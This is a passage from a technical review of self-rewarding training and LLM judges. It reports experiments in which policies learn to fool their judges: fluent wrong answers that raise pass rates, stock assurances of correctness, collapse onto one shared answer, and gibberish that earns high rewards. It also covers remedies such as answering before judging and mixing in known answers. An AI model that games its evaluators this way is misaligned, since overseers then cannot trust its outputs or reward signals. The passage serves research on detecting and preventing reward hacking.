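Gandhi and colleagues used a copy of the starting model as the judge. In self-rewarding training, the policy judges its own answers, usually without a correct answer to compare them with, and trains on its verdicts. The method needs few human labels, and the judge may improve along with the policy. However, a model that makes a mistake when answering may also overlook it when judging.

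### Three rounds on Llama 2 70B

Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), using Meta's base model Llama 2 70B. In the first round, they fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. Only the second and third rounds used the model's own verdicts.

In the second and third rounds, the latest model wrote four answers to each new request and graded each answer out of 5 three times. The answer's score was the average of its three grades. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO, which continued from the previous round's weights. The second round used 3,964 pairs and the third used 6,942.

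| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, according to GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length relative to round 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate measures another model's preferences, and it rose while answers more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain and leave open whether reward hacking occurred. They also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and answers from later rounds did better. This is evidence of a real improvement, although the sample was small and the raters were the researchers.

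The model also agreed with human rankings more often, though this test used a fixed set of human-written answers instead of the model's own, increasingly long ones. Its arithmetic accuracy fell slightly. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics.

### Arithmetic with a hidden answer key

Zhou tested self-rewarding on GSM8K with a hidden answer key. The main policy was Qwen3-4B. Zhou suppressed its reasoning by switching off its thinking mode and asking only for a final answer and a trace of the working in a fixed format. This kept accuracy near 20 per cent, so the judge had many wrong answers to assess.

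In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them from 0 to 1 without seeing the answer key. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. DPO then trained the policy on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question.

After two rounds, Zhou tested the policy on 1,319 new questions. The average pass rate (the share of answers the judge accepts) rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent over three seeds, while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. In a five-round extension, the pass rate stayed near 90 per cent and accuracy did not measurably change.

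Zhou also scored the answers with a frozen copy of the starting model, which accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers written before training and 89 per cent of those written afterwards. Because the frozen copy did not change, the rise cannot be due only to the judge becoming more lenient. The wrong answers the frozen copy accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, and were neatly structured but contained arithmetic errors.

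A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the judge–truth gap changed by less than one point. The inflated pass rate therefore came from training on the verdicts, not from DPO alone. But even perfect feedback barely improved this policy in two rounds, so the judge was not the only reason accuracy stayed flat.

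Other models gave more mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as both policy and judge, showed the same pattern more weakly. As a judge, it initially accepted only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers. With Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose from about 65 per cent to between 81 and 86 per cent in three of five seeds, while accuracy stayed near 24 per cent. In the other two seeds it did not rise, so a single run could have missed the effect.

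### Where the accepted answers come from

Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 96.4 per cent of the correct answers and 65.1 per cent of the wrong ones:

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

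So about 72 per cent of the accepted answers were already wrong before training. In the one seed for which Zhou lists the rates separately, the true-positive rate hardly changed, while the false-positive rate rose to 90.6 per cent. Almost all the increase in the pass rate therefore came from wrong answers.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

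The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer. Both rates then equal 1, and the gap equals 1 − accuracy. The table compares this maximum, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gaps Zhou measured after training.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Measured gap | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
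| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | – |

Accurate policies show small gaps because they produce few wrong answers for the judge to accept, so a small gap does not mean that the judge is good at catching errors. When Qwen3-4B could reason, the gap was only 8.6 points, but the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The negative gap on factual questions means that the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

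Zhou calls the ceiling falsifiable, but it can't be falsified if accuracy and pass rate are measured at the same time, because no pass rate exceeds 100 per cent. A ceiling based on accuracy before training can be falsified if training makes the policy less accurate.

Zhou also proposes an early-warning score, the starting false-positive rate multiplied by the starting share of wrong answers. The score separates the exposed settings from the safer ones but does not reliably rank similar policies. Among four sizes of Qwen3, the 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score, 0.30, but the second-largest gap.

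### Why a panel of three judges did not help

A natural remedy is to accept an answer only if judges from different developers all accept it. Zhou did this with the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
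| All three must accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

These figures come from the seed in which the panel did best. Over three seeds, it accepted an average of 65 per cent of the wrong answers after training. It was barely stricter than Llama alone and rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

Much of the failure comes from how often each judge accepted wrong answers. If their verdicts had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 47 per cent of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). It accepted another 8 points because the judges tended to accept the same ones.

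Shared tendencies weaken a panel of judges. Suppose that half the wrong answers look convincing and half look poor, and that each of three judges accepts 80 per cent of the convincing ones and 20 per cent of the poor ones, or 50 per cent overall. If their verdicts were independent, all three would accept 12.5 per cent of wrong answers (0.5³). But all three accept a convincing answer 51.2 per cent of the time and a poor one 0.8 per cent of the time, so the panel accepts 26 per cent. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, the figure rises to 51.2 per cent.

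Zhou proves that every voting rule in which an additional vote in favour can never turn acceptance into rejection has this problem. The proof assumes that the judges' verdicts have only plausibility in common. A judge that checked the answer in some other way could still help.

Training against the panel did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that took no part in training also rose, from 56 to 85 per cent.

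### Answering before judging

Zhou then tried to make the judge work out the answer itself. One prompt told it to solve the problem and reject the policy's answer when uncertain. On a subset of 128 questions, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. In a second version, the judge could see the policy's answer but had to write its own first, and the program accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 per cent.

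With the second version, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. In Wang's problem about the drawings, it would have to arrive at 31 instead of 41. If the judge's answer does not depend on the one it sees, then

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The judge solved about 93 per cent of the problems, so this limit was about 7 per cent. The measured rate was lower because two wrong solutions seldom give the same number. The rate under the first prompt, 71.9 per cent, was far above the limit, which suggests that seeing the answer influenced the judge's own solution.

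Zhou calls this influence "anchoring". *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied a related effect, in which information about an earlier evaluation influences a judge's new score. In the case where the researchers tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect.

However, Zhou's comparison changed two things at once. The judge had to answer first, and acceptance required an exact match, whereas the first prompt had left the verdict to the judge. The fall from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent therefore measures the combined effect of both changes.

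The setting also favoured the remedy. The judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved only about 20 per cent. A developer with such a capable judge could train the policy directly on the judge's answers.

Zhou also used this kind of check as the training reward, with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The check prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

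### Where the remedy fails

The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the task. Zhou tested this on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and hidden tests determined which ones worked. Zhou had the judge select a program and did no training. When the judge chose from 16 programs instead of taking a single one, the gap grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that worked hardly changed.

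Having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points with an 8-billion-parameter judge, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged itself, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points because most of its solutions were wrong. This limits the remedy on problems that the policy can't yet solve, where it would be most useful.

On open-ended tasks such as essays, two good answers can have little in common, so a mismatch with the judge's own answer is not evidence of a fault. A judge can still write its own answer first, as a prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) requires. But it then has to decide which answer is more helpful and relevant, and a persuasive answer can influence that decision. Zhou did not test such tasks but suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric in advance.

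Even when the criteria are fixed in advance, a judge can be wrong about whether an answer meets them. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined 4,096 answers from a policy trained against rubrics. Their mean score was 0.83, but it fell to 0.42 when a judge regraded them under instructions not to reward mere claims of correctness. In 41 per cent of the groups, all eight answers had received full marks, so GRPO could not use the rubric score to distinguish them.

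*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biased a rubric judge toward answers that praise themselves. The policy learned to exploit this bias on both datasets. The biased score kept rising, while the score without the bias fell or levelled off.

### Large gains before a collapse

Zhou's policies did not become more accurate, but a policy that can write out its reasoning may benefit greatly from its own verdicts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. After each solution, the current policy answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes".

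Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, almost exactly as in runs that used the answer key. Much longer training then made accuracy fall sharply while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with stock assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer many times.

Averaging the rewards from four judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy also peaked and then declined with some separate frozen judges, so the problem did not depend on the judge and policy sharing weights.

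These runs show why a high starting accuracy offers only temporary protection. At 90 per cent accuracy, the gap can't exceed 10 points, but if training makes the policy less accurate, that limit rises and the judge can accept more wrong answers.

### Rewarding agreement instead of a verdict

A policy can also be rewarded for agreement among its own answers, without judging them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. Each solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

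On two collections of competition problems, this worked about as well as training with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The policy eventually wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. That answer earned the full reward because all 32 solutions agreed on it.

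This failure looks different from the one Rentschler and Roberts saw, because persuasive phrases don't increase the reward when no judge reads the solution. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that the damage from majority voting can be confined to the final answer. In its runs, the policy inserted a consistent wrong answer, but most of the reasoning stayed orderly and performance on programming and general knowledge hardly changed.

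*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five rewards based on a model's agreement or confidence. Nearly all the settings tried eventually made the policy worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found one exception in its long runs, a small model specialised in mathematics that remained stable with majority voting.

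He and colleagues also used a confidence reward to train the policy separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, training only made the policy surer of the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

This explains why a policy becomes more certain of a wrong answer, but not why it gives the same answer to every problem. He and colleagues also found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and led to reward hacking with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) starts from this finding and models each problem with its own parameter, plus one shared parameter that pushes the policy towards the same answer on every problem. With N problems, each individual parameter gets only 1/N of the training, while the shared one is trained on all of them.

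The shared push can grow only while the policy is still undecided on most problems. With more problems, the policy takes longer to make up its mind on each one, which gives the push more time. For problems with two possible answers and three samples each, collapse begins at about

N = log(1/δ) / (λ² × log(0.096 / F)), where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the starting probability of the more likely answer, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's influence, and δ is the size of the initial random push. F measures how fast the policy becomes surer of its preferred answer, and its maximum is 0.096. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, collapse begins at about 660 problems if p is 0.6 and at about 3,400 if p is 0.7. Above about p = 0.79, the model predicts no collapse.

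Ding's simulations agreed with these predictions. In a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models), removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. Predictions made from the network before training were less accurate and underestimated the risk, partly because the strength of the influences changed during training.

### Mixing in known answers

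A small number of known answers can prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answers for a fraction of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable during long training with 10 per cent of the answers and declined only slightly with 1 per cent.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. Their use of logarithms in the reward may be another reason. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 when the judge does not have the answer, which adds 0.095 to the reward. If the judge has the answer and the solution is wrong, the probability may fall to 0.0001, which lowers the reward by 9.1. If this happens on 1 per cent of problems, the average loss is 0.091 and the average gain is 0.094, so the two nearly cancel. Dividing by the standard deviation would have reduced the effect of such large penalties,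 but their variant of GRPO does not do this. They did not test this explanation.

Shafayat and colleagues used known answers only to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so 1 per cent of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point. This method preserves the gain in accuracy but does not allow training to continue past the peak.

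Two of their other methods made training last longer. In one, the starting model produced all the majority labels in advance, so the policy could not change the labels by changing its answers. In the other, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without an answer key by how often the model's solutions agreed.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives more direct evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse. The share of correct majority labels fell steadily before performance dropped, and training became stable when the researchers removed the wrong labels. They needed the true answers to do this, so the test identifies the cause but does not provide a remedy that works without those answers.

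Other methods use a small set of known answers to judge which of the model's own labels to trust. *TraPO* (2025) uses labelled problems to guide learning on unlabelled ones. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal features of correct and incorrect solutions to the labelled problems, then uses the differences to assess the policy's rewards on the unlabelled ones. With 10 per cent of the labels, its policy did better than one trained with all of them.

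Known answers and verdicts can also reward different qualities. In a reading task, Rentschler and Roberts rewarded a model for matching the answer key and added a verdict on whether the text supported its answer. On a separate test of faithfulness to a text, accuracy was 61.8 per cent with the key alone and 70.4 per cent with both rewards. But average accuracy on the kinds of questions used in training fell from 62.1 to 57.0 per cent.

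### A theory of why self-rewarding works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, argue that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it, and each round trains the policy on n pairs of its own answers. They measure the starting policy's uncertainty with

κ = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the likeliest answer)

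If the likeliest answer has a probability of 50 per cent on half the questions and 10 per cent on the rest, κ is the average of 2 and 10, which is 6. They prove that when κ is large compared with n, there are problems on which no method of this kind can reliably succeed in one round. After T rounds, however, the share of questions on which the policy gives its likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

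(1 / (γδ√n)) × (1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2))

Here c is the lowest probability that the most likely answer has on any question in any round. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely one. The term with κ shrinks exponentially as T grows, and the rest of the bound falls as the number of pairs increases.

Making a policy more confident can greatly improve its accuracy. If a policy answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and spreads its other answers among many wrong ones, training that concentrates on the most likely answer will bring its accuracy close to 100 per cent. This would explain the early gains with majority voting. Training on one problem can also help a policy solve others. He and colleagues trained policies on six problems, one at a time, where the most rewarded solution was usually wrong, and the policies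 still learned to solve two other problems.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the ideal result of training, that c and γ stay above zero in every round, and that the KL penalty is suitable. Even under these assumptions, it gives only limited support to the claim that repetition overcomes a poor start. Because c also covers the starting policy, κ can never exceed 1/c. The second term in the bracket is therefore never larger than the first, so extra rounds can reduce the bracket by at most half.

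The reward also differs from the written verdicts used by Yuan and colleagues and by Zhou, since a judge may prefer an answer that the policy considers unlikely. Most importantly, the theorem guarantees only confidence, not correctness. A policy that gave every question the same answer with complete confidence would satisfy it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a less favourable counterpart for majority voting, where the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 1, leading to reward hacking if that answer is wrong.

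## Twelve pairings of judge and policy on the same questions

In Zhou's experiments, the model judged its own answers, so the policy and the judge started with the same abilities. Wang instead trained two policies against separate, frozen judges to find out what determines how fast and how far a policy learns to fool its judge.

The result may depend on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a game in which the overseer and the system it oversees both have Elo ratings, like chess players. It estimates that with a gap of 400 points and several levels of oversight, the success rate is 51.7 per cent in debates but only 9.4 per cent in a war game. If the gap matters most, a mediocre judge is good enough for a weak policy. Alternatively, the result may depend mostly on the judge's own errors, whichever policy it scores.

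### Why both models have to vary

Suppose an experimenter trains one policy against a judge with 3 billion parameters (3B) and then against one with 7 billion. If the larger judge accepts fewer wrong answers, the reason could be its greater ability or its larger lead over the policy. Separating the two requires a crossed design, in which several policies train against the same judges. The experimenter can then look for a pairing where the judge is less able but has a larger lead over the policy.

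Wang chose two such comparisons in advance. One compared the 0.5B policy trained against a 3B judge, 6.3 times its size, with the 1.5B policy trained against a 7B judge, 4.9 times its size. If the size gap between judge and policy determines how long a judge remains reliable, the 3B judge should last at least as long as the 7B judge. If the judge's own ability determines it, the 7B judge should last longer.

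After brief fine-tuning, the two Qwen2.5 policies solved 33 and 61 per cent of 200 held-out GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The 0.5B policy trained against seven judges and the 1.5B policy against five, with two to four random seeds per pairing, for a total of 42 runs. The judges were publicly released instruction-tuned models that were given each solution but not the correct answer. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code and ran the experiments under Wang's direction.

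### AUC and the fooled fraction

Wang measured each judge's ability by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The judge scores the correct answer higher in three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge reaches 1.

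AUC does not depend on a cut-off, unlike a false-positive rate. Wang calculated it from each policy's own answers before reinforcement learning, so it varies with the policy. The Qwen 3B judge had an AUC of 0.844 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.808 on the larger one's.

Wang also defined the gap in terms of skill instead of size:

gap = log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

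Accuracy here is the policy's greedy accuracy at the start. The 3B judge's lead over the 0.5B policy is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. The 7B judge's lead over the 1.5B policy is about 1.5, so the 3B judge has the larger lead by this measure too.

The judges accepted between 16 and 56 per cent of wrong answers before training, so comparing their later false-positive rates directly would be misleading. Wang therefore calculated how much of the remaining room the policy had used up:

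fooled fraction = (false-positive rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. With the 0.5B policy, the Qwen 3B judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86, so the fooled fraction was (0.86 − 0.265) / 0.735, or about 0.81.

The table measures the depth of the hacking by the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, and its speed by the number of steps until the fooled fraction reached 0.3 and stayed there for two consecutive five-step windows. The last column gives greedy accuracy on the held-out problems.

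| Judge | Policy | AUC | Fooled fraction | Steps to 0.3 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 14 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 17 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 49 | 33% |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 19 | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 23 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 17 | 21% |
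| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.98 | 18 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.97 | 17 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.65 | 23 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.41 | 45 | 61% |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.80 | 34 | 44% |

### Better judges and different families

No pairing made the policy measurably better at arithmetic. The largest average gain in held-out accuracy at any point was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error for 200 problems. Some single runs gained more, up to 8.5 points, so a small improvement remains possible. Accuracy fell against the weaker judges. Yet the share of held-out answers the judge accepted rose wherever Wang recorded it, for example from 57 to 91 per cent with the 0.5B policy and the Qwen 3B judge.

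The wrong answers that the judge accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in them. Of the 220 that Wang and an AI agent read, 127 first went wrong in the plan, such as by leaving out a step, and 54 in a calculation. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so extra length does not explain why the judge accepted them.

The higher a judge's AUC, the less deeply the policy tended to fool it. Across the 12 pairings, the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.69 (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge also did better, as Liu and colleagues found for non-reasoning judges.

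Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of how easily the policy fooled it. With the 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction levelled off at 0.37 for the Qwen 7B judge, 0.67 for Llama 8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2 7B. Differences in AUC explain only part of this spread, because the Llama and OLMo judges had nearly the same AUC. Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3B also had almost equal AUCs with the 1.5B policy, but the policy fooled the Qwen3 judge sooner and to a greater extent.

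Wang screened eight other measurements of the judges on the first eight pairings, looking for a better predictor. The most promising was a calibration slope, which measures how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's raw score. Wang fixed the prediction formula before testing it on three new judges. Ranking by AUC put all three in the correct order of depth, while ranking by the slope reversed one pair. This is weak evidence for AUC, since a random ranking of three judges would be correct one time in six.

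The judge's model family also affected the policies' style. With the Llama 3B judge, some policies stopped marking the final answer with hash signs and instead wrote "The answer is", a common phrase in Llama's own answers. The policies kept the original format in all eight runs with the Qwen 3B judge.

Wang also had the Llama 3B judge rescore wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. The fooled fraction was at most 0.05 for answers from training against the weakest Qwen judge, and 0.07 to 0.36 for answers from training against the 3B and 7B judges. A second judge from another family may therefore catch most errors that a weak judge misses, but fewer of those that a strong judge misses.

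### How soon the policies fooled their judges

Both comparisons chosen in advance contradict the idea that a judge with a larger lead over the policy takes longer to fool. The 0.5B policy brought the 3B judge's fooled fraction to 0.5 in about 26 steps, while the 1.5B policy needed about 90 steps with the 7B judge, even though that judge had a smaller lead. The smaller policy had also moved less from its starting point when the fraction reached 0.3, with a KL divergence of 5 to 7 compared with 14 to 16. In the other comparison, between the 0.5B policy with the Qwen 1.5B judge and the 1.5B policy with the 3B judge, the policy facing the judge with the larger lead again fooled it sooner.

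Wang used four of the judges with both policies. If the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how soon the policy fools the judge, the 1.5B policy should fool each of the four sooner, because it is closer to them in ability. It took longer with three of them and slightly less time with the Qwen 7B judge. Judge ability does not explain this either, because every judge had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. Several of these differences are small or come from only two runs per pairing, so they don't establish an effect of policy size.

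The correlations are less decisive than the comparisons. Speed had a correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, but both intervals include zero. For depth, only the correlation with AUC is clearly different from zero, but the gap might still predict depth equally well. For any one policy, the gap is a transformed AUC minus a constant, so both measures rank that policy's judges identically. Wang could therefore distinguish the measures only by differences between the two policies.

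The gap should matter most when the judge is weaker than the policy, but the design barely covers that case. Wang first tried a 0.5B Qwen2.5 judge with the 1.5B policy, but the judge's AUC was 0.581, below the preset minimum of 0.60. The replacement, Qwen3 0.6B, was smaller than the policy but solved nearly as many problems, 58.5 per cent compared with 61. It also came from a newer model family and used a different chat format.

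The policy did not fool this judge sooner than it fooled the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge. It also had little room to fool this judge to a greater degree, since the fraction for the 1.5B judge was already 0.97. The pairing therefore gives no evidence of a gap effect, but it was a poor test for one. Later experiments with a critic used judges that are clearly weaker than the policy.

### More accurate samples from the same policy

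The answers the policies wrote during training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings. With the Qwen 3B judge, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy's training answers rose from 51 per cent to a peak of 74 per cent. This apparent learning conflicts with the flat accuracy on the held-out problems.

The difference arises because the policy samples each token from its probability distribution during training, and one unlucky choice can spoil a solution that greedy decoding would get right. If training makes the likely tokens even likelier, fewer solutions are spoiled, although the policy's preferred answers stay the same. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this sharpening, defined as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain of. Greedy decoding approximates sharpening without any training.

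Wang tested the explanation by giving policies the 200 held-out problems after 50 steps and comparing them with their starting models.

| Policy and judge | Change in sampled accuracy | Change in greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, Qwen 3B | +12.9 points | +0.4 points |
| 1.5B, Qwen 3B | +23.2 points | +3.5 points |
| 0.5B, Qwen 7B | +14.7 points | +2.6 points |
| 0.5B, OLMo-2 7B | +12.1 points | −1.9 points |

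None of the changes in greedy accuracy is distinguishable from zero. Most of the improvement in sampled accuracy came on problems that the policy already solved with greedy decoding. On these, the 1.5B policy's sampled accuracy rose from 49 to 79 per cent. They made up 58 per cent of the problems, so they account for about 17 of the 23 points gained. On the remaining problems, sampled accuracy rose from 12 to 22 per cent, a small gain that did not change the answers greedy decoding gives.

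One of Wang's checks failed because the starting policies' greedy accuracy was two to three points lower when remeasured. Wang could not find the reason. The table compares only figures measured in the same way, so the discrepancy probably does not affect the conclusion.

An experimenter who recorded only training accuracy would have concluded that training against the Qwen 3B judge had taught the larger policy a good deal of arithmetic. The experimenter also could not have detected hacking from the rise in accuracy, since in 33 of the 42 runs the fooled fraction reached 0.3 before training accuracy peaked.

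Sharpening also occurs in ordinary post-training, where it can reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 released models with their base models on three benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. The released models did better on a single attempt. But in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, they gained less than their base models from up to 128 attempts, even after allowing for their higher starting accuracy.

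On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma-4-31B failed all 128 attempts on 12 per cent of the tasks, and the released version did so on 44 per cent. Post-training also raised the share of tasks that the model solved on every attempt from 0 to 26 per cent. The developers have not fully disclosed how they trained these models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the change is due to reinforcement learning.

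### The same training with correct answers as the reward

Greedy accuracy may have stayed flat because the judges' scores gave the policies nothing useful to learn, or because the runs were too short for any reward to help. To find out which, Wang repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, using two seeds per policy, and tested the trained policies on 500 held-out problems.

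After 150 steps, the 1.5B policy's greedy accuracy had risen by 5.4 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The judges' rewards were therefore the reason this policy made no progress in the main experiment. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, and one of its two runs got slightly worse. Its flat accuracy in the main experiment therefore can't be attributed to the judges' rewards, although its collapses in accuracy can. Zhou's control had a similar limitation.

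At step 50, the policies trained on correct answers also showed mainly sharpening. The early rise in sampled accuracy therefore comes from this kind of training and is not a sign that a policy is exploiting its judge.

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, found a related effect when they trained Qwen3-0.6B on competition mathematics with correct answers as the reward. Forty training steps raised accuracy by 26.4 points. They then moved the untrained model's weights once, in a direction estimated from its own answers without any rewards. This raised accuracy by 13.8 points and made the answers about four times as long. They had used a trained model to decide how far to move the weights, but the result suggests that about half the gain came from the model's existing tendency to write out longer working.

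### Why a judge's effect depends on the policy

Wang's judges were not trained specifically for judging, and the link between AUC and depth may not hold for judges that were. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5B model to check mathematical answers against the correct ones. Training raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49 to 62 per cent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. They then used it to judge answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

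After about 450 steps, a 7B policy began to earn high rewards for single symbols or long gibberish, and its true accuracy collapsed. No hacking appeared when the less accurate original model was the judge, although in separate tests that model also accepted about a fifth of such answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not strong enough to find these weaknesses. Rewards from xVerify-3B, a judge trained to give only a verdict, stayed close to the true ones throughout.

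An error in the judge can affect training only if the policy writes the kind of answer that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a starting policy produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. The kind with the highest product was the first to be exploited in all 12 of their main runs where hacking occurred, whereas the judge's false-positive rate alone identified the first weakness exploited in 6.

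The policy also affects how much it can learn from a good reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* traces this to reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the answers a policy is likely to write. If those answers all receive nearly the same score, training has little to work with, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

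1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to answers that include a worked example and 0.1 to all others. If a policy includes one in half its answers, the reward variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8², or 0.16. If a policy includes one in only 1% of its answers, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.8², or about 0.006. With the same reward model and other things being equal, the minimum training time is about three times as long for the second policy.

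To test this, the researchers compressed a gold model's scores so that every ranking stayed correct but the differences shrank. A 2.8B policy trained on these scores improved more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models. Across the reward models they compared, the improvement in gold score after one pass over the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed scores, and the researchers do not suggest that accuracy is harmful.

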